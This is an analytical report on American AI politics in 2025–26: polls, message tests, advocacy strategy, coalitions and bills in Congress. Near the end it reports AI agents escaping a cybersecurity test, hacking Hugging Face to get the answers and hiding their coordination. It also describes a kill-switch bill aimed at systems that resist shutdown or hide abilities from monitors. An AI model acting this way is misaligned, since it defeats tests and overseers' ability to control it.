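Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue system or for helping a terrorist as for a teenager's death. A power plant shutdown is far less severe than extinction, but it is a concrete example of loss of control that voters took seriously. The result suggests that a general liability law like the AI LEAD Act could attract people with either concern. It also suggests that the public's apparent focus on near-term harms depends partly on how abstractly pollsters describe the alternatives.

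Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on candidates. They told each respondent a candidate's party and one of the candidate's positions on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, but not elsewhere. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but the size of the effects is doubtful, because people who say a position would change their vote may only mean that they like it. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt". None of the positions concerned extinction or the testing of advanced AI, so the experiment can't show whether a candidate would gain or lose by talking about either.

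The survey also tested a populist message, Hawley's claim that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", without naming him. About 44 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent for the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation. Pope Leo XIV's milder statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment won 60 percent. Hawley therefore had a receptive audience, but a message for voters uneasy about AI could win more agreement without attacking a rich elite.

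### Opinion in late 2026

By the fall of 2026, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found this in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

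These questions measure general unease about AI and don't show which harms people had in mind. Opinion in late 2026 also can't explain what members did in 2025.

### The message test of October 2025

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tried to avoid the main weakness of these polls by making people choose between messages. In its test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers set quotas for different groups and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

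The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times and each theme ten times. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. Fifteen questions settle 75 comparisons, some of them repeats, while 18 messages can form 153 pairs, so no single respondent's answers cover every pair directly. A thousand people's answers together still give a reliable ranking. People also can't call everything important, as they can when they rate each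 message separately.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages on children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject appeals to people almost regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lowest, with existential risk last.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about mass-casualty weapons, which are a catastrophic risk, appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So the test doesn't show that voters ignore very large dangers, and a Republican member of Congress might do fairly well by talking about terrorists using AI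 to build weapons.

A ranking can't show whether any of the messages persuade people, because some message has to win each round even if none of the four would move anyone to act. The size of the gaps can also mislead. If every respondent found a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, the jobs message would always beat it, just as it would if the difference were enormous. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have needed to include a comparison group that saw no message and count how many people in each group changed their minds, signed a petition or called their representative. They wanted to find messages that would have these effects, but they recorded which messages people preferred.

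With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can drag down the average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real" did so poorly that the average would have been about zero without it. The test didn't include a message that combined themes, such as one linking the safety of children to the safety of advanced AI, so it provides little evidence about how combined messages perform.

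The researchers' focus groups complicate the result on jobs, because participants cared deeply about work but seldom saw it as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This might help explain why members of Congress talked so much about jobs but wrote so few bills about them, though a few focus groups are weak evidence for that.

All four authors work for organizations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper recommends campaigns about everyday harms, which Seismic had already been promoting. But the authors say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. They explain the failure by saying that people avoid thinking about death and struggle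 to imagine exponential growth. This explanation is less secure than the ranking because, as they acknowledge, they inferred it from research on other subjects.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill three weeks before the fieldwork, so these results can't have led them to emphasize jobs over superintelligence in their press release. Earlier polls or ordinary political instinct could have led them to the same choice.

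### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024 with a comparison group and 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

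The experiment had four groups of participants. One read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

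Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three of those would look like real effects by chance alone.

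| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
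| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is a modest effect but came from just five short news items. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Most of the changes in that concern were slight increases, as if bad news about AI in one respect made people a little warier of it in others.

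The only result in the table that supports the complaint about distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction and disappeared in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance. But the two experiments differed. Half of the second sample was British, and each participant in it rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them, so a small effect in some circumstances is still possible.

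Whichever headlines they had read, people in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of harms like bias and misinformation, which is odd. Many may have used the top of the scale for anything bad. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks". The ratings support this if worry means thinking a harm is likely, but not if it means thinking the harm would be serious.

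Like ordinary polls, the experiments let participants raise one rating without lowering another, so the ratings don't show how people divide their limited attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings. The result is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people complacent about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about what happens after months of news coverage, or when people have to choose which cause to spend time on.

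### The reverse effect

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about near-term harms. The dispute over bundling is about the reverse effect, dilution, in which attention to near-term harms crowds out attention to catastrophic risk. Their main result therefore doesn't show whether a campaigner seeking action on superintelligence can safely talk about chatbots and children.

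Reading about near-term harms could change people's concern about extinction even if reading about extinction doesn't change their concern about near-term harms. Near-term harms are familiar, and people in the experiments already rated them highly, so five headlines about extinction were unlikely to reduce that concern. Concern about extinction starts lower and has no news events behind it, so it might fall more easily. Many stories about biased or rude chatbots could make AI look like an ordinary faulty product, but they could equally convince people that AI companies are careless and make warnings of catastrophe more believable.

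Hoes and Gilardi collected data that bear on this, because one of their groups read only headlines about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. They plot every group's ratings but don't estimate in the text how those headlines changed concern about extinction. Another researcher could calculate this from the public data. A better test would show people stories about near-term harms and then have them divide something limited, such as a research budget or a committee's hearing time, among different AI risks.

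Like Hoes and Gilardi, most other scholars have examined whether talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, rather than the reverse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for this claim in policy or public debate, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, accepts that individuals are not distracted in this way but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

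Those open questions are the important ones for Congress. None of these experiments tested legislators or their staff. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on chatbots can't spend the same afternoon on loss of control. One issue could therefore crowd out the other in Congress even if worrying about one doesn't make people worry less about the other.

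Internet searches offer a small hint about public interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* shows that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to AI. Searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak at the same time, which the paper treats as a by-product of the news about a boy's suicide. The only evidence for this spillover is timing, and the number of searches for extinction stayed very low.

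## The advocates' argument over combining issues

Campaigners against extinction risk have to decide how to use the little attention Congress gives them. Some start with chatbots and lost jobs. Others insist on talking about extinction first, and a few would rather avoid mass politics and work out specific policies with officials.

### Three strategies

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, says extinction is his main concern but that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination." In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he urges them to seek out parents who worry about their children and neighbors who oppose data centers. Alexander McCoy, who led the left-wing half of the campaign group Humans First, makes the same case in terms of political power. He expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law and thinks the organized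 groups that turn up will shape it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also supports this approach, since extinction came last in its message test.

McCoy calls lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms" of the unaccountable power of a few billionaires and executives. This argument would persuade a populist more easily than someone who fears superintelligence, because a system that nobody knows how to control would be just as dangerous if an elected government ran it.

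Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put extinction first. According to Transformer, they treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades but have since turned to it. Soares toured with their book, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI defends the same approach in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). His method is to get people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians, and then explain the danger. Alfour writes that the people who advised ControlAI to focus on "current issues" instead "were wrong."

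The main argument for starting with extinction is that the measures most likely to prevent superintelligence, such as an international halt, are drastic, and a senator worried only about chatbots has no reason to support them. Advocates may also have barely tried speaking plainly about extinction risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that most of the world's top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, partly because many organizations censor themselves. The estimate is a guess, but it fits the 2025 hearings, where members rarely raised loss of control unless a witness had done so first.

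Leicht objects to building a mass movement around either message. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay, he argues that movements need fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits when they see deaths fall, but nobody can see whether extinction risk has fallen. Leicht therefore expects an AI movement to drift toward whatever its members find most satisfying.

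Leicht prefers expert research and negotiation, backed by narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model for such a group is Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. So he accepts work on near-term harms and objects only to combining all the issues in one movement.

Working quietly with officials has its own weakness, because a policy that few voters have heard of is easy to reverse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the quiet approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded.

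### Coalitions of left and right

On June 30, 2025, the day before the Senate struck the state-law moratorium, the Alliance for Secure AI launched two television ads in the Washington area. The campaign cost at least $100,000, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The version for Fox News and Newsmax opened with Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk put them at 20 percent. Steve Bannon then warned that technology companies' productivity gains meant eliminating workers. The version for CNN and MSNBC featured clips of Sanders and the journalist Ezra Klein talking about jobs.

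In its advertisements, the Alliance warned conservatives about both extinction and job loss, but warned liberals only about job loss. The choice of clip was clever because Cruz was the moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz that evening, but the advertisements probably made little difference because she was under so much other pressure.

That September, Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance and once organized for the conservative Tea Party movement, called on skeptics of Silicon Valley to "unite and rally the public" (Steinhauser (2025)). The group later gave more attention to jobs. In March 2026 it launched a website that counts job losses in which AI was a reported factor, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*.

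The Future of Life Institute built a wider coalition. It brought about 90 union officials, church leaders, conservative academics and progressive organizers to New Orleans, where they ratified a set of principles on AI. Two of the institute's pages, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains the principles, and *Keep The Future Human* (2026), date the meeting to January 26–28, 2026. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* also puts it in January 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, places it in "early January", and the Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an article generated by AI, places it in January 2025. The organizer's own dates are the most reliable, and they put the meeting too late to explain anything Congress did in 2025.

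The declaration contains 33 principles. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others would protect children from emotional manipulation, require labels on AI-generated content, and make developers liable for defects. One principle combines child safety and catastrophic harm in a single sentence, calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

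Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the support of 94 percent of attendees, but the institute had chosen whom to invite and included nobody from the AI industry. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign's own website, lists ControlAI and Pause AI among the signatories, so groups that put extinction risk first were willing to sign a document that combines it with other issues.

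In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute reports that 83 percent of Americans it polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. Respondents could agree with both statements, so these results don't contradict the message test. The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states.

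Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing." They have the same opponents, but it is less clear that they want the same thing, given how far apart Sanders and Josh Hawley are on remedies for job losses.

Humans First tried to unite the left and the right in one organization. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a March 2026 meeting of about 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, in a Manhattan church. McCoy led the group's left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organize the rally of January 6, 2021, led its right. A month later the group announced it was now a conservative organization with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026)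 that the original idea "just wasn't going to work" because left and right speak and organize so differently. Joe Allen, a cofounder and former correspondent for Bannon's show, left over the split.

The declaration has lasted longer than the joint organization, but signing a statement asks much less of people than working together every week.

### How one worry could lead to another

Concern about near-term harms draws in people who would otherwise ignore AI policy. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that when she heard about the moratorium, her first thought was that it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Opposition like hers also protected state bills on catastrophic risk.

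The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic risk, used a similar approach with congressional staff. Jason Green-Lowe, its director, says the center held panels on AI and music, education or national security mainly to meet staffers who had not heard of it. He also says that paying close attention to any aspect of AI usually reveals some of its more threatening risks. That seems likely for a panel on national security but less so for one on music, and he gives no example of a staffer who changed their mind this way.

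Trust can help too, since a union leader is more likely to listen to a warning about superintelligence from someone who has taken her worries about schools seriously. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, told Nguyen that she had talked for months with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and that the two groups had been "on parallel tracks" without knowing it. But this trust is fragile. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

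A shared opponent makes a coalition stronger. Weingarten thought her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers alone, but that they would become nervous if it joined with other unions, religious groups and allies on the right. This approach succeeded against the moratorium. It would be less useful with members of Congress who associate loss of control with China, since anger at American companies gives them no reason to restrain those companies.

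A remedy that people want for different reasons is probably the most durable way to link the issues. PauseAI US accepts anyone who worries about AI, for any reason, if they agree with its proposed solutions, above all a pause in developing AGI. This keeps the group from drifting away from its goals, but it excludes people who want safer chatbots without a pause.

### What particular policies would do

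The argument that one remedy would address both near-term harms and loss of control is stronger for some policies than for others. The table compares what several proposals would do about each.

| Policy | Near-term harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI companions for minors | Protects children directly | No effect |
| Testing chatbots for encouraging suicide | Protects users directly | No effect, unless the testers later look for other dangers |
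| Testing the most advanced systems before release | Limited effect | Could reveal dangerous behavior, but only once a system exists |
| Liability for ordinary injuries | Compensates families and encourages care | Encourages some care |
| Right to sue only over very large disasters | No help to a single family | Encourages care about disasters that leave survivors |
| Pause in building data centers | Could limit electricity prices | Could slow development in the United States but move it abroad |

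A ban on AI companions for minors does nothing to prevent loss of control over AI. A company could check every user's age, close its companion service to teenagers, and still train a system that resists being shut down, without the government learning anything about it.

A law requiring tests before release could serve both aims by giving one agency the power to check chatbots for dangerous advice and the most advanced systems for attempts to escape control. The agency would need different tests for each, but it could use the same staff, legal powers and access to companies for both. Parents would have a reason to defend its budget, while an agency concerned only with superintelligence might struggle to protect its own. A weak law could do harm, though, because a company whose product passed an easy child-safety test might advertise it as safe in general.

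Testing before release would not address MIRI's concern about systems that a company keeps to itself. The Future of Life Institute's declaration deals with this by calling for tests before companies deploy chatbots and for a review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. A coalition could easily secure the chatbot tests without securing the review before development.

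In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, urged the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she had joined the cause because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults commit crimes. Her concern about these near-term harms seems to have led her to support regulating advanced AI. But the Center for AI Safety, which works on extinction risk, had set up her organization, so the idea of testing may have come from the center.

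Shared support for liability also depends on the details. The AI LEAD Act covers individual injuries, but the Center for AI Policy's model law would let groups of people sue only if an AI disaster had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. That rule would not help Megan Garcia or the Raines, so a parents' group would have little reason to lobby for it.

### How the larger danger could drop out

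A broad coalition may win a weaker law than people worried about extinction want. Leicht points out that many policies would satisfy voters who want AI regulated but would not make advanced AI any safer. A politician who passes one can take credit and turn to other issues.

Partners with other aims may also take over the coalition. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data center construction until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep electricity prices down. Transformer notes that the bill does not define "safe" or "effective", and calls AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind it. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs.

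Humans First also took up other aims. By the summer of 2026 it was helping to organize protests against data centers. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found that the protesters interviewed at one in New Jersey knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop a local building project, but a company could respond by building somewhere else. In October the group published a platform that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Export controls might slow the development of advanced AI abroad, but visa restrictions are mostly an immigration issue.

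Child-safety campaigns can have hidden aims. Spitfire News criticizes Humans First from the left because one of its organizers praised Marsha Blackburn's AI plan. The outlet says Blackburn has strongly implied that the Kids Online Safety Act is meant to stop children from becoming transgender. Endorsing her hurts a group that needs progressive allies.

The AI industry can also appeal to child safety and jobs. In late 2025 a nonprofit linked to an industry-funded political committee ran advertisements saying that protecting children, jobs and intellectual property required AI standards that let American companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. To distinguish itself from that campaign, one that talks only about children and jobs would have to explain which laws it wants, which most advertisements don't do.

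Leicht also worries about credibility. He argues that policymakers pay attention to a few thousand callers because they take them as a sign of a wider mood, so the calls count for less once policymakers learn that an advocacy group organized them. He had already warned in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in May 2025 that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

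Extreme statements can damage credibility too. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Being associated with violence or violent language threatens groups that lead with extinction at least as much as broad coalitions.

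Radical protest sometimes helps moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but it made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees moderates and radicals as separate, but he doubts it would happen in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

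Dilution happens most directly through carve-outs. In 2025 supporters of preemption repeatedly offered to spare child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk. Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with stronger enforcement, in exchange for overriding many state laws on developing AI. His account suggests that an offer could also tempt coalition members who care mainly about catastrophe. They might accept that bargain and leave allies who depend on state law to fight alone.

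### Do the worries compete?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that worries about AI usually complement each other. Learning one reason to fear a technology seldom makes people less afraid of it for other reasons. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support this claim. He adds that most measures against near-term harms either help with extinction risk or have no effect on it. He allows exceptions for some short-term fixes that would stop working on more powerful systems, and for cases where people must divide a fixed amount of money.

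But Congress has limited committee time, and a senator can ask a party leader for only so many favors. When Hawley demanded a floor vote on the GUARD Act, he used influence he could not also use for his bill on testing advanced AI. Mowshowitz acknowledges that focus is sometimes limited in politics, and that opponents may attack only the weakest of several arguments.

Political capital can grow, though. A senator who passes a popular children's bill gains allies and a reputation for results, and aides who have learned how AI companies work can use that knowledge on the next bill. Mowshowitz is probably right about voters' beliefs and about what most AI laws would do. His argument is weaker on the congressional calendar, where even a harmless children's bill takes up time.

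### The astroturfing charge

Critics say some of these coalitions are fronts. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. He traced it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, but its website did not mention them. Schachtel argued the group's real aim was censorship. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared the article, and Musk called it "troubling".

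The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruists had secretly planted conservatives in Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, told NBC News that the center had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay from donations. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen said. Kremer said the group had taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of this work, and that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years.

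That last claim is a stretch. According to Transformer, Moskovitz's main foundation gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, which was only a little over two years before Kremer spoke. She has also said that Humans First has not yet repaid the loan, and would not say how large it is. (Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder.)

Schachtel was therefore largely right about who founded the group, but he offers much less evidence about its motives. The Center for AI Safety has warned publicly about extinction since 2023, so its aim was hardly secret. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is also not censorship. Schachtel himself writes that the coalition's architects "harvested" these views rather than building them, and he allows that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine.

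The charge fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because its declaration openly states the ban on superintelligence under the first of its five headings. The publicity had a different emphasis. In Hardin's launch announcement, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, spoke about harmed children, lost jobs and concentrated power, but did not mention extinction. The text of the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and its press release differed in emphasis in a similar way.

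Humans First faced accusations of left-wing ties even after it became openly conservative. The Washington Examiner reported a pro-Trump group's claim that effective altruists hire Republican lobbyists as "cover". In July, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) accused Humans First of recruiting Green Party figures and Democratic activists for its protests.

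The industry's groups are no more open about their funding. Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the industry's legislative agenda, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Some child-safety organizations quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it.

Leicht had predicted such attacks six months before Schachtel's article. He also argued that opponents had defeated the moratorium because senators believed the opposition was grassroots. Much of it was, but the Future of Life Institute was also lobbying at the time, and the Alliance for Secure AI was running television advertisements. This organized support evidently did not ruin the opposition's credibility, but by 2026 critics were looking much harder into who funded it.

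### What advocates report from Congress

Advocates' accounts of meeting congressional staff are some of the only evidence of what happens in private. The most detailed account comes from Green-Lowe, who wrote in the spring of 2025 that the Center for AI Policy had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. He found that many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. In three cases a congressional office accepted the center's edits to a bill, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed.

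The account supports two of the strategies. The center spoke plainly about catastrophic risk and still got meetings with senior staff, which suggests that the subject did not put them off. But Green-Lowe reports that one of the most common questions was what some other group thought of a proposal, because offices prefer bills that have a chance of passing. A coalition can answer that question better than a small organization.

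Green-Lowe was appealing for money and warned that the center would close without new funding within 30 days, which gave him a strong reason to present its work as successful. He does not name the offices that accepted his edits, because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts. A count of meetings measures how hard a group worked rather than how many people it convinced. Staffers are polite to visitors, and those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't.

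Green-Lowe anticipates the point about politeness and replies that senior staff met the center repeatedly and sometimes asked for its advice, which is better evidence than the total. One of his claims can be partly checked. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the center had endorsed, later wrote to AI executives about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed language from the center's candidate survey, but Kean might have written a similar letter anyway.

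ControlAI's figures from Britain need the same caution. Alfour reports that the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. If the briefings produced all of that support, they convinced nearly three-quarters of those briefed. The figures are good evidence that politicians will sign a warning about extinction when asked directly. But signing carries little risk for them, and Alfour was using the numbers to defend his own strategy.

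Advocates can also describe a defeat as a success. Four days after the letter from Trump's allies, Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded the president to back off an executive order on AI. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, he eventually signed a reduced version, which Kremer claimed as a win.

Some advocates admit the problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach, tells readers to "discount accordingly." Donors seem to have discounted Green-Lowe's account too. He wrote his appeal because the center's traditional funders, who knew the field and shared many of its aims, had declined to keep funding its work.

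## Whether concern about children and jobs led members on to extinction risk

By September 2026 members of Congress were discussing human extinction far more openly than a year earlier, which allows a rough test of whether concern about near-term harms leads to concern about extinction. If it does, members who worked on children or jobs in 2025 should have taken up catastrophic risk sooner than their colleagues. If it weakens concern about extinction instead, they should have kept to narrower bills. The test is rough because AI changed a great deal between the two years, and news that alarmed everyone would have influenced both groups at once.

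### The April roundtable

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held the roundtable where Eli Crane asked about "engineering our own destruction". Most members raised more familiar problems, according to the account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid using a person's likeness in AI pornography. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" and doubted that Congress would act in time.

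Crane, Eric Burlison and John McGuire had all questioned witnesses at the September 2025 hearing on the future of AI, so their remarks at the April roundtable can be compared with what they said seven months earlier. Crane asked mostly about jobs in September and about destruction in April, which is the order to expect if concern about jobs led on to concern about extinction. Burlison moved in the opposite direction. In September he asked how anyone could give AI values, but in April he compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. McGuire asked in September when the singularity would come, and in April he worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. This is a fear of AI disobeying people, but few of those who warn about loss of control have this kind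 of case in mind.

Many members at the roundtable were openly worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model, so Crane's alarm could have come from that news as easily as from his concern about workers. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the members he didn't think AI was going to kill anyone in the room, but he still wanted serious federal funding for safety research.

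### Frontier bills in July

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the test's answers. Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to conceal their coordination. On July 23 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off.

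The bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, initially covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. These incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown order or hiding abilities from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime.

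The definition excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", which leaves a gap, because the Hugging Face attack began as a test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's servers, but the bill should probably make that explicit. The bill also applies to companies that make the system available to others, so it might not cover a system that a company kept entirely to itself. MIRI had found a similar weakness in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

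The sponsors of the AI kill switch bill did not present it as an extension of work on children or jobs. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu warns of systems that "go rogue" and Moran of people losing the ability to control what they build. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who calls the bill a step in the right direction, is the only person in the announcement who mentions extinction. On August 6, 2026, Lieu said Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking companies (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office).

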